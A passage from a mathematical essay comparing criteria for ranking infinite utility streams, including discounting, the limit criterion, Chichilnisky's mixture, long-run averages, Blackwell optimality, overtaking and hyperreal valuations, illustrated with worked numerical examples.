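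The discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present because, when one stream is ahead of another, changes far enough in the future cannot reverse the ranking. Suppose one stream is ahead by 0.1 when $\delta = 0.9$. The steps from 51 onwards always contribute less than 0.05 to either stream's sum, so changing them cannot eliminate the lead. The limit, the lower limit and the long-run average are all dictatorships of the future.

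The two faults are less alike than their shared name suggests. Under discounting, the time after which changes can no longer reverse the verdict depends on how close the comparison is. If the lead is 0.001 instead of 0.1, changes as late as step 93 might still reverse it. Every step can determine the result of some comparison under discounting, whereas no finite set of steps can do so under the limit criterion.

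Chichilnisky satisfies both axioms by adding the two kinds of criterion together. With exponential weights, her formula is

$$W = \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t u_t + (1-\lambda) \lim_{t\to\infty} u_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. She proves that every continuous ranking that satisfies the axioms, responds to each generation's utility and trades generations off at fixed rates has this general form. The weights in the sum need not be exponential, and some more general function of the distant future can replace the limit.

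For the three streams introduced earlier, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.9$ give:

| Stream | Half the discounted sum | Half the limit | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Q | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5001 |
| R | 5.0001 | 0.5 | 5.5001 |

The mixture ranks R above Q, as Strong Pareto requires, and it would still give Q a value of about 0.5 if Q's benefits started after a million steps instead of a hundred. Its ranking of P and Q depends on $\lambda$, which the axioms don't determine. It ranks Q above P when $\lambda$ is below about 0.09.

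Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, explains the mixture by analogy with a finite number of generations. One could give each generation less weight than the one before and add some extra weight to the last. But an endless future has no last generation, so the extra weight doesn't fall on any particular generation. If stream Q dropped to 0 after a million steps, its limit would be 0 and the mixture would value it at only about 0.0001. The mixture therefore gives substantial weight to benefits that last forever, but it gives long finite ones almost as little as discounting does.

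### Why the mixture often has no best plan

Suppose a society has a utility of 0.5 per year and can start a reform at any time. The reform brings twenty years at 0 and then 1 in every later year. If $\delta = 0.9$, the discounted sum is 5 without the reform and about 1.2 if it starts at once, so discounting alone recommends never starting it. The limit recommends starting it but doesn't care when. With $\lambda = 0.5$, starting in year $T$ has a mixed value of

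$$W(T) = 3 - 1.89 \times 0.9^T.$$

That is 1.11 for starting at once, 2.34 for starting after ten years and 2.99 for starting after fifty. A longer finite delay always gives a higher value, but never starting gives only 2.75. There is therefore no best time to start, as in Wyeth and Hutter's waiting example.

Beltratti and colleagues wrote in 1993 that mild conditions could ensure an optimal path for the mixture. In 1997 Chichilnisky stated a more demanding theorem for a similar model of a renewable resource, in which an optimal path exists if and only if the discount rate falls to zero over time. This excludes exponential discounting. A planner with a falling rate becomes more patient and eventually wants to reach the green golden rule for the sake of the weighted sum itself. Maximizing either part of the mixture then leads to the same destination, and the planner has no reason to keep postponing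 it.

Chichilnisky suggests weights of the form $t^K$ with $K$ negative, which make the discount rate inversely proportional to $t$. She compares this with the way people respond less to a change in volume when a sound is already loud. The total weight is finite only if $K$ is below −1, not for every negative $K$ as she claims. Weights of $1/t$, for example, have an infinite sum.

Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, identify another way the mixture can fail. In their model, a society can save until it has enough capital to support a chosen level of utility forever. This takes a finite time, and the limit equals that level however long it takes. If sustainable utility has no upper bound, neither does the value of the mixture. Chichilnisky avoids this case by requiring bounded utilities, but her requirement doesn't guarantee a best plan,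 since utilities are bounded in the reform example too.

The mixture can also make an agent change its plans. At time 0, the discounted value of everything after year 50 is multiplied by $0.9^{50}$, or about half a per cent, while the limit has its full weight. If the planner starts afresh in year 50, the discounted part regains its full weight and the limit's weight stays the same. The relative weights therefore change, which violates Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. In the reform example, a planner who intended to start in year 50 would find, on reaching that year, another fifty years of delay attractive.

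Like Lattimore and Hutter, Ekeland and colleagues therefore look for strategies that no planner at any time wants to depart from, and they find a whole range of them. Suppose that both parts of the mixture use the same utility of consumption, that the discount rate is 5 per cent, and that the limit has a weight of 0.4 after the discounted part is rescaled to make the two comparable. A society that starts with plenty of capital can then settle at any lower level of capital where an extra unit returns between 3 and 5 per cent a year. An ordinary discounter would run capital down until the return reached 5 per cent.

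For a society that starts with less capital than an ordinary discounter would hold in the long run, the only such strategy they find is the ordinary discounter's own. So putting weight on the limit can lead a rich society to preserve more of its capital, but it doesn't lead a poor one to build up more.

### Streams that never settle

The stream 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on has no limit, so the limit criterion can't value it. Every bounded stream does have an upper limit and a lower limit, and either can replace the limit in the criterion. The lower limit is the lowest level that the stream keeps returning to or approaching. In this example, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is 0.

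Ranking streams by their upper limit is extremely optimistic, since a stream with one good step in every million, and a utility of 0 otherwise, ranks equally with a stream in which every step is good. Ranking by the lower limit is just as pessimistic about a stream with one bad step in every million. Neither limit is additive. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... add up to a constant stream of 1, whose upper and lower limits are both 1, but their upper limits add up to 2 and their lower limits to 0.

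Under a *Banach limit*, the value of the sum of two streams does equal the sum of their values. Every bounded stream has a value, which equals the ordinary limit wherever there is one, is never negative if the utilities are all non-negative, and stays the same if we delete the first step and move the rest forward. These properties determine the value of 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Deleting its first step leaves 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., so both streams have the same value. They add up to a constant stream of 1s, which has value 1, so each has value 1/2.

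For other streams, the properties don't determine a value. One example is a stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. Because its runs of 1s and 0s keep getting longer, some Banach limits value it at 1, others at 0, and others at any number in between. An agent has to pick a Banach limit, although it has no obvious reason to prefer any.

A planner also can't write down the function they have picked. The Hahn–Banach theorem proves that such functions exist but doesn't provide a formula for calculating them. Chichilnisky uses the same theorem to extend the limit in her mixture to all bounded streams. She claims as one advantage that the mixture ranks every pair of streams, unlike some of its rivals. For streams without a limit, however, the theorem guarantees that a complete ranking exists but doesn't give a planner a way to calculate it.

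An agent who uses a Banach limit must also give up an axiom called *monotone continuity*, as *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) explains. Applied to streams, the axiom means roughly that a bounded benefit loses all its importance as its starting date moves further away. But a Banach limit gives a permanent benefit of 1 the same value whether it starts tomorrow or in a billion years. It gives each step a weight of 0 but all the steps together a weight of 1, so no weighted sum of stage utilities can reproduce it.

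### Taking the limit before or after averaging

When the future is uncertain, an agent could take the limit of each possible history and then average those limits, or it could average across histories at each time and then take the limit of the averages. The two procedures can give very different answers.

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything she has in every round. With probability 0.6 her money doubles, and otherwise she loses it all. After $n$ rounds she has $2^n$ with probability $0.6^n$ and nothing otherwise, so her expected wealth is $(2 \times 0.6)^n = 1.2^n$:

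| Rounds | Chance of still having money | Wealth in that case | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 in 165 | 1,024 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 27,000 | about 1 million | 38 |
| 50 | 1 in 120 billion | about 1,100 trillion | 9,100 |

The gambler's expected wealth grows without bound, so its limit is infinite. But with probability one she eventually loses everything and stays at 0, so the expected limit of her wealth is 0.

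Using sums instead of limits doesn't avoid the problem. The gambler's expected gain in the round after the $n$th is $0.2 \times 1.2^n$, and these expected gains sum to infinity. But she goes broke with probability 1, and in each history where she does, her gains and losses add up to −1, so the expected value of their sum is −1. The identity from the start of this section holds within each history, so taking expectations before the limit causes the same problem as taking them before the sum.

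Expected utility is an average over whole histories, so the limit must be taken within each history before averaging. A gambler who cares about her final wealth should therefore assign a value of 0 to the policy of always betting. Stopping after $n$ rounds is better, since her expected final wealth is then $1.2^n$, but this grows with $n$, so she again has no best time to stop.

Bounded utility can remove the conflict. Suppose the gambler's utility for wealth $w$ is $w/(1+w)$, which never reaches 1. Her expected utility after $n$ rounds is then less than $0.6^n$, so it approaches 0, as does her utility in almost every history. More generally, the two orders agree whenever the stage utilities have fixed bounds and converge in every history.

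If utilities are bounded but don't converge, the expected upper limit can differ from the upper limit of the expected utilities. In an example from Mayr and Munday, a fair coin decides between the utility streams 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and 1, 0, 1, 0, .... Each has an upper limit of 1, so the expected upper limit is 1. But the expected utility at every step is 1/2, so the upper limit of the expected utilities is 1/2.

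### Unattractive or inconsistent?

This example also shows when a criterion based on limits does violate the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms, *independence*, implies that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it must also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which it gets. An agent that averages first and then takes the upper limit values each of the two streams at 1 but the coin toss at 1/2, so it prefers either stream to the toss. With the lower limit, it would value each stream at 0 and the toss at 1/2, so it would prefer the toss, which also violates independence.

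An agent that takes the upper or lower limit of each history before taking expectations avoids this problem. If stage utilities are bounded, the utility of each history is bounded too, and the agent ranks policies by its expected value, as the axioms require. The same is true of the ordinary limit when every history has one. Such an agent can be indifferent to a million years of avoidable misery. This is a strong objection if stage utilities measure how well people's lives go, but a weak one if they measure the gambler's progress towards her target, because she has no use for a fortune she will lose.

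## Is the long-run average a workable alternative?

The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has no limit, but its long-run average, the value that $S_T/(T+1)$ approaches, is 1/2. The running average is exactly 1/2 after an even number of steps and slightly more after an odd number, by an amount that shrinks to zero. If the stage utilities do converge, the average approaches the same number, because any finite beginning makes up a shrinking share of the total. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, therefore calls the average a generalisation of the limit. The long-run average is also 1/2 for the stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, to which different Banach limits assign values anywhere from 0 to 1.

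Some bounded streams have no average. Suppose the blocks of 1s and 0s double in length, so that one 1 is followed by two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on:

| Steps so far | Number of 1s | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.68 |
| 63 | 21 | 0.33 |

The running average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3. Its lower limit, 1/3, is the *lower* long-run average, and its upper limit, 2/3, is the *upper* long-run average. *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci 1998) shows that the gap can be much wider. If each block is 99 times as long as the one before, the lower and upper averages are 1 per cent and 99 per cent.

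A long-run average can also exist and still leave out infinitely many benefits. Suppose a stream gives 1 at every square-numbered step and 0 at every other step. Only a thousand of the first million steps give 1, and that share keeps falling toward 0, so the long-run average is 0 even though the sum is infinite.

### The go player

A LessWrong commenter described a man who plans to play go in a coffee shop forever. He gains 1 for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If he plays slowly, each game takes an hour and he wins 70 per cent of the time, so he nets $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ an hour. If he plays quickly, he fits in three games an hour and wins 60 per cent, so he nets $3 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.6$. Both expected totals are infinite, so the undiscounted sum can't rank one above the other. The average is higher for playing quickly, which is the correct choice.

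The commenter then added a local professional who offers lessons. Each week of lessons costs 50, keeps the player away from the coffee shop, and turns 1 per cent of his remaining losses into wins. After $n$ weeks, quick play nets $3 - 2.4 \times 0.99^n$ an hour. A player who maximises his long-run average would take the first week of lessons, even at a price of 50 million, because one-off costs don't affect the average. For the same reason he would take a second week, then a third, and so on, so he would never play again and would lose 50 a week.

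Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds a similar failure in the waiting example and remarks that "immortal agents are lazy". An agent that will live for $m$ steps gets the best average by acting at step $m$. As $m$ grows, the agent acts later, and in the limit it never acts.

### Averages as very patient discounting

To compare a discounted sum with an average, we multiply it by $1-\delta$, so that the weights add up to 1 and a constant stream of 1s is worth 1. This *normalised* discounted value turns out to be a weighted average of the running averages. Writing $A_T = S_T/(T+1)$ and using $u_t = S_t - S_{t-1}$, we get

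$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t u_t = (1-\delta)^2\sum_{T=0}^{\infty}\delta^T S_T = \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} (1-\delta)^2 (T+1)\,\delta^T A_T .$$

The weights on the $A_T$ add up to 1. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the weight on any finite set of times shrinks to 0, so only the late running averages matter. For every bounded stream, the normalised discounted value therefore ends up between the lower and upper long-run averages. If the long-run average exists, the discounted value converges to it. The converse is also true for bounded streams but is harder to prove, and Marinacci credits it to Littlewood.

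The discounted value can swing much less than the running average. For the doubling blocks, the discounted value also never settles, but as $\delta$ approaches 1 it moves only between about 0.497 and 0.503, because it blends running averages from a wide range of times. In *Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits*, Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang (2013) give a stream that is 0 from step $k!$ up to step $2k!$, for every $k$, and 1 otherwise. The running average of this stream has a lower limit of 1/2, but the discounted value never falls below about 3/4 once $\delta$ is close to 1. Both the running average and the discounted value have an upper limit of 1.

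In *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, Khan and Stinchcombe (2014) use this link to interpret the average as the view of a society that expects to last a very long time, though not forever. They divide the expected total up to a random final date by the expected number of steps. With a constant chance of ending, this ratio is the normalised discounted value. They then let the expected lifetime grow, and require neighbouring steps to have nearly equal weight. Without that requirement, a planner could put all the weight on alternate steps and value 1, 0, 1, 0, ... at 1. In their fishery model, a planner with these patient preferences achieves the long-run utility of the largest catch the stock can sustain forever.

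### Average first, then bias

A patient discounter doesn't ignore early costs and benefits altogether. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call a policy's long-run average its *gain*. Its *bias* is what we get by subtracting the gain from every expected reward and adding up the differences. In a problem with finitely many states, the discounted total of a stationary policy from a given starting state is

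$$V_\delta = \frac{g}{1-\delta} + b + r(\delta),$$

where $g$ is the gain, $b$ is the bias and the remainder $r(\delta)$ vanishes as $\delta$ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can pay 5 now and receive 0.1 at every later step. This is worth

$$-5 + 0.1\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-\delta} - 5.1.$$

The average is 0.1 and the bias is −5.1, made up of the payment of 5 and the 0.1 missing from the first step. The offer is worth taking only if $\delta$ exceeds 50/51, or about 0.980. At a price of 5,000, the threshold is 50,000/50,001. An agent maximizing the average would pay either price, but the expansion shows how patient an agent must be for paying to be worthwhile.

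If two policies have the same average, the first terms cancel and the choice depends on the bias, which is the undiscounted sum after subtracting the stream's own average from every stage. Streams Q and R both have an average of 1. Q falls short of that by 1 at each of its first hundred steps, so its bias is −100. R gains an extra 10 at the start, so its bias is −90, and a sufficiently patient discounter prefers it by almost 10. The undiscounted sum gave the same numbers when we subtracted 1 from every stage, but that subtraction was arbitrary and ruined the value of P. Subtracting each stream's own average lets P keep its 10. Adding a constant to every stage raises every average equally and leaves every bias unchanged, so the zero point doesn't need to be meaningful.

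When the corrected sum doesn't converge, Boone and Tuynman average its partial sums. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... differs from its average by 1/2, −1/2, 1/2 and so on. The partial sums of these differences alternate between 1/2 and 0, so their average, the bias, is 1/4. For 0, 1, 0, 1, ... the bias is −1/4, so starting with the 1 is better by 1/2.

Two options can tie on bias as well as on average reward. A reward of 1 at time 0 and a reward of 1 at time 1 both have an average of 0 and a bias of 1, but anyone who discounts prefers the earlier one. The difference between their discounted values, $1-\delta$, is part of the remainder. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to break ties in this way, so as to find the shortest policy among those most likely to succeed. If two policies both succeed 90 per cent of the time, one in 50 steps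 and the other in 100, the shorter one scores higher under any discount factor below 1. But if the factor is below about 0.997, a third policy that takes 10 steps and succeeds only 80 per cent of the time scores higher than both.

### Policies that stay optimal

A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold that is itself below 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists in every problem with finitely many states and actions. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines the usual proof before extending the idea to agents that also care about risk. With the steps filled in, it runs as follows:

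1. At each discount factor, some stationary policy that doesn't randomise is optimal from every state. There are finitely many such policies.
2. The discounted total of each one, from a given state, is a ratio of two polynomials in $\delta$.
3. The difference between two such ratios is either always 0 or equal to 0 at only finitely many values of $\delta$.
4. Beyond the last of these crossings, the ranking of the policies never changes. A policy that is optimal there remains optimal all the way up to 1.

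A Blackwell-optimal policy has the best average, the best bias among policies with that average, and so on through every later term of the expansion. It is therefore as patient as a policy chosen by the average alone, but it does not sacrifice early rewards needlessly.

Finding a Blackwell-optimal policy can be hard. If we knew an upper bound on the threshold, we could pick a larger $\delta$ and solve an ordinary discounted problem, but the work grows with $1/(1-\delta)$. Earlier researchers found problems with $n$ states in which this number has to be around $2^{n/3}$, which is about a billion for 90 states. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) prove tighter bounds, for two-player games as well as single agents, in terms of the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the probabilities.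 Such bounds need some restriction on the size of these numbers because, in the example of paying 5, we can push the threshold as close to 1 as we like by making the later benefit smaller. Researchers still don't know whether an algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time.

Boone and Tuynman ask whether an agent can learn such a policy when it has to estimate the rewards from noisy data. In their example, one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and the other earns $2+\theta$, but the first has better immediate rewards. The first policy is better if $\theta$ is exactly 0, because of its bias, but the second is better if $\theta$ is positive, however small. No finite amount of data can rule out a tiny positive $\theta$.

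Their algorithm handles this by treating policies as tied when their estimated values differ by less than a margin, which shrinks as data accumulate. The probability that it recommends a wrong policy falls to 0. But it can stop and certify its answer only if there is exactly one *Bellman-optimal* policy, one that passes the one-step optimality tests for both average and bias. This condition is the same whether the goal is the best average, the best bias or Blackwell optimality. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake made while learning.

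### Where the guarantee fails

The go player's problem has infinitely many states, one for each number of weeks of lessons. Suppose he plays around the clock when he isn't taking lessons, pays at the start of each week and discounts by the week. His best plan is then:

| Weekly discount factor | Weeks of lessons | Net gain per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 | 1.35 |
| 0.999 | 207 | 2.70 |
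| 0.9999 | 428 | 2.97 |

Each discount factor has a best number of weeks, but that number grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. No policy has the best average either, because one more week always brings the player's average closer to 3 an hour.

The link between discounting and averages can also fail when the agent optimises. In Ross's waiting problem, an agent that stops at step $n$ receives nothing up to then, 1 at each of the next $n$ steps, and nothing afterwards, so its long-run average is 0 whenever it stops. An agent that maximises its average over $T$ steps stops halfway and achieves 1/2. A discounter gets a normalised value of $\delta^n - \delta^{2n}$, which peaks at 1/4 when $\delta^n = 1/2$. So as the agent becomes more patient, the best value approaches 1/2 if we model patience as a longer horizon $T$, or 1/4 if we model it as a $\delta$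 closer to 1, although no policy has a long-run average above 0.

The identity still holds for any single stream, but the agent picks a different stream for each $T$ and each $\delta$. *Lack of Equality between Abel and Cesàro Limits in Discrete Optimal Control* (2020) reports that the two optimal values agree in the limit if they converge uniformly, meaning at a common rate from every starting state. Bishop and colleagues note that they always agree when there are finitely many states. Even then, the long-run average of an individual policy with memory can fail to converge. For example, with one state and two actions, worth 0 and 1, an agent can produce the doubling blocks.

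### Axioms for patience

Marinacci asked which preferences justify using the average. One natural axiom is that a completely patient agent gives every period equal weight. With finitely many periods, this means that their order doesn't matter. But if we allow every reordering of an endless stream, a stream with a 1 in every second period must tie with one that has a 1 in every fourth, because some reordering turns one into the other. Together with his other axioms, this version implies that the agent ranks streams by the lower limit of their per-period utilities, so the frequency of good periods doesn't matter.

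He therefore allows only reorderings that preserve how often each level of utility occurs. This restriction, together with a technical condition and *time invariance*, the condition that no finite set of periods matters, yields the long-run average wherever it exists. Critics of the limit criterion reject time invariance, so someone who cares about the present has no reason to accept this derivation.

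For streams without an average, Marinacci's axioms lead to the Polya Index. To compute it, we average over the last small fraction of the steps so far, take the lower limit, and let the fraction shrink to 0. The doubling blocks have an index of 0, because at the end of each block of 0s the last tenth of the steps were all 0s. The more common criterion, the lower average, gives them 1/3. Marinacci could not identify the extra axiom that would single out the lower average.

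His axioms also include a preference for smoothness, meaning that mixing two equally good streams never makes the agent worse off. As with the limit criterion, this can conflict with independence if the agent takes expectations before valuing each history. For example, swapping the 1s and 0s in the doubling blocks gives a new stream that also has a lower average of 1/3. But a coin toss between the two streams gives an expected utility of 1/2 at every step, so an agent who takes expectations first prefers the toss to either stream.

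Nakamura defends the average as a fair way to treat generations. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking can satisfy the standard Pareto principle and also treat any two generations impartially. Nakamura keeps continuity and impartiality but weakens the Pareto principle, so that it guarantees an improvement only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount. This permits the tie between Q and R, which differ in only one step. With further axioms about the time horizon and about adding the same change to two streams, the long-run average is the only possible ranking for bounded streams whose long-run average exists. If the ranking must also respect all such additions for the remaining bounded streams, it has to use one of a restricted class of Banach limits.

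### Averages in repeated games

Game theorists have used the long-run average, which they call the *limit of means*, to model players who repeat a game forever. Marinacci cites the "folk theorems" of Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley and of Ariel Rubinstein, which assume completely patient players. Roughly, such theorems show that self-interested players can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on them.

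Suppose two players each get 3 per round if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. They agree to punish any defection with two rounds of mutual defection. A player who defects every time cooperation resumes gets 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, for an average of 7/3, which is less than 3. Because a punishment lasts only two rounds, carrying it out doesn't lower the punisher's long-run average, so the threat is credible.

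By the same reasoning, a single defection doesn't lower the long-run average either, so the average gives a player a reason not to defect too often but no reason to avoid defecting once. A player who discounts does have a reason to avoid it if $\delta$ is above about 0.62, because defecting once then brings $5 + \delta + \delta^2$ over three rounds, which is less than the $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2$ from cooperating.

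### Discounters who grow more patient

Hutter instead keeps the agent's discount weights fixed to dates and asks how the agent, as it gets older, values the rest of a reward stream. At step $k$, this future value is the weighted average of all rewards from $k$ onwards. He proves that if the weights never increase and have a finite sum, then for any bounded stream of rewards, the long-run average equals the limit of the future values whenever both exist.

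The long-run average and the limit of future value need not both exist. With exponential weights and $\delta = 0.9$, the future value of the reward sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... alternates forever between 0.53 and 0.47, depending on whether the next reward is 1 or 0. For the sequence of one 1, two 0s, three 1s and so on, the value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent looks ahead.

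With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, half of an agent's remaining weight at step $k$ falls on the next $k$ steps, so its horizon grows in proportion to its age. The runs in that stream grow more slowly than the horizon, so the future value converges to 1/2. Hutter shows that this proportional growth is the borderline case, in which the future value converges if and only if the average does. If the horizon grows faster still, as with weights of roughly $1/(k \ln^2 k)$, even the future value of the doubling blocks converges to 1/2, although they have no average.

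The theorem compares two measures of the same stream, so it doesn't imply that such an agent maximises the average. Given a choice between P and Q at step 1, an agent with weights of $1/(k(k+1))$ values P's immediate 10 at 5 and everything Q offers, from step 101 onwards, at 1/101, so it chooses P. Its long-run average is then 0 instead of 1.

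## Can infinite totals be compared through their differences?

Neither the undiscounted sum nor the long-run average distinguishes Q from R, but subtracting Q from R at each time shows that R is better. The difference is 10 at time 0 and 0 at every later time, so it sums to 10.

In 1965 the economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed comparing plans for economic growth in this way. One stream *overtakes* another if its partial sums are larger from some time on. R overtakes Q because it is ahead by 10 at every time, and Q overtakes P because its partial sums are larger from time 110 onwards.

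Comparing differences also requires no meaningful zero point for utility, because subtracting 1 from the utility at every stage of both streams leaves their difference unchanged.

David Gale proposed a slightly more lenient rule, *catching-up*, in 1967. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, compare the two rules. Write $D_T$ for the lead of stream $x$ over stream $y$ at time $T$, meaning the partial sum of $x$ minus the partial sum of $y$. Under catching-up, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

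$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} D_T \ge 0 .$$

So $x$ may stay behind forever, as long as the shortfall shrinks to zero. Take the stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... and the same stream one step later, 0, 1/2, 1/4, .... Both add up to 1. The first stream's running total leads by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, so it overtakes the second, but under catching-up they tie. Catching-up therefore agrees with the undiscounted sum whenever both totals are finite, while overtaking can disagree with it.

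Neither rule guarantees a best option. If the go player adds another week of lessons, the new plan eventually overtakes the previous one, but every plan that includes some play overtakes taking lessons forever.

### When the lead keeps changing hands

Some pairs of streams swap places endlessly:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream x | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Stream y | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
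| Lead of x so far | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

Neither overtaking nor catching-up can rank x and y. Jonsson and Voorneveld instead discount the difference and let the discount factor approach 1:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t (x_t-y_t) = -1+3\delta-3\delta^2+3\delta^3-\dots = -1+\frac{3\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

The discounted difference is 0.42 at $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.49 at $\delta = 0.99$, and it approaches 1/2 as $\delta$ approaches 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion, *limit-discounted utilitarianism*, therefore ranks x above y. In general, it counts one stream as at least as good as another if the lower limit of the discounted difference as $\delta$ approaches 1 is at least 0.

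The criterion uses discounting without favouring earlier dates. A reward of 1 at time 0 ties with a reward of 1 at time 1, because the difference in their discounted values, $1-\delta$, tends to 0 as $\delta \to 1$. Blackwell optimality, by contrast, prefers the earlier reward. If two streams have the same long-run average and each has a well-defined bias, the criterion compares their biases. Here the biases are −3/4 for x and −5/4 for y, so x again leads by 1/2.

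Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that their criterion ranks every pair that catching-up does and never reverses the order, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. Suppose a stream gives 1 at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Compared with the same stream delayed by one step, its running total is 1 ahead at those times and level at all others. Catching-up ranks it higher because it is ahead infinitely often and never behind. But the times when it is ahead become so rare that its long-run average lead is 0. The limit of the discounted difference is also 0, so Jonsson and Voorneveld's criterion ranks the two streams equally.

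Limit-discounted utilitarianism leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Suppose one stream gains 1 at times 4, 12, 48, 240 and so on, and loses 1 at times 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on. Its running total alternates between 1 and 0 over longer and longer periods. As $\delta$ approaches 1, its discounted value keeps swinging between about 3/4 and 1, so the stream can't be ranked against a single gain of 0.9.

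### What a postponement costs

Stream y is stream x delayed by one step, with a 1 inserted at the front. Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's *compensation principle*, the right compensation for such a delay is the stream's long-run average, if it has one. The average of x is 3/2, so the 1 falls short by 1/2, which is the limit of the discounted difference.

The average is a natural compensation for postponing x by one step. Suppose some amount $c$ compensates exactly, so that x and $(c, x)$ are equally good. By stationarity, putting another $c$ in front of both preserves the tie, so $(c, x)$ and $(c, c, x)$ are equally good, and therefore x and $(c, c, x)$ are too. These last two streams differ only at their first two steps, where x has 0 and 3 and $(c, c, x)$ has $c$ and $c$. If streams that differ at finitely many steps rank by their totals, then $2c = 3$, so $c$ is the average, $3/2$.

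Jonsson and Voorneveld characterise their criterion by combining this principle with Strong Pareto and *additivity*, which requires that adding the same stream to both options never changes their order. For pairs of bounded streams whose differences either have a finite sum or eventually repeat in a cycle, limit-discounted utilitarianism is the only reflexive and transitive ranking that satisfies all three conditions.

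The main idea of the proof is to treat the running lead as a stream itself. In the example, the lead is $s = -1, 2, -1, 2, \dots$. Subtracting the postponed stream $0, -1, 2, -1, \dots$ from $s$ gives $-1, 3, -3, 3, \dots$, which is x minus y. By additivity, choosing between x and y is the same as choosing between $s$ and $s$ postponed without compensation. Postponing $s$ lowers its value by its average, which is 1/2.

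Some economists object to any criterion that ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, ... above 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., as overtaking, catching-up and limit-discounted utilitarianism all do. Jonsson and Voorneveld note that a criterion that calls these streams equally good, on the grounds that half of all generations do well in either, cannot satisfy both Strong Pareto and stationarity. If the streams tie, stationarity implies that they still tie with a 1 in front of both, so 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... ties with 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The latter ties with 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... by assumption, so 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... must too. But 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... at time 0 and equal to it at every later time, so by Strong Pareto it must rank higher.

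### Infinite totals as numbers

Overtaking can show that one stream is better than another, but it doesn't measure how good either one is. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns values to divergent sums using the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones.

An endless sequence of real numbers represents each hyperreal, and Ord represents the value of a stream by the sequence of its partial sums. The partial sums of 1, 1, 1, ... are 1, 2, 3, ..., and he calls this number ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so 2, 2, 2, ... has the value 2ω. The same method gives:

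| Stream | Total after n steps (n at least 100) | Hyperreal value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 |
| Q | n − 100 | ω − 100 |
| R | n − 90 | ω − 90 |
| 1 at every square-numbered step, otherwise 0 | √n, rounded down | √ω, rounded down |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 2ⁿ − 1 | 2^ω − 1 |

R is worth exactly 10 more than Q, and both are worth infinitely more than P. The fourth stream has a long-run average of 0. Its value is infinite, but it is an infinitely small fraction of Q's.

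Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Every set that omits only finitely many positions is large, so the first hundred partial sums of Q make no difference. The construction must also classify every other set as large or not, and a *free ultrafilter* does this consistently. For any set, it counts either the set or its complement as large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is also large, and so is the overlap of two large sets.

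Whether x is worth more than y depends on the choice of ultrafilter. The lead of x over y is −1 at odd positions and 2 at even ones, so x is worth 1 less than y if the odd positions form a large set and 2 more if the even positions do.

Ord treats a comparison as determinate only if it gives the same result on every ultrafilter. A set of positions is large on all of them only if it omits finitely many positions. One stream is therefore determinately better than another exactly when it is ahead from some time on, which is again the overtaking criterion. Fixing a single ultrafilter would rank every pair, but nobody can specify one completely. Ord also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, on the intuition that the odd positions are large on half of them. For x and y that would give a lead of 1/2, as limit-discounted utilitarianism does, but he has not yet found a satisfactory way to define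 the average.

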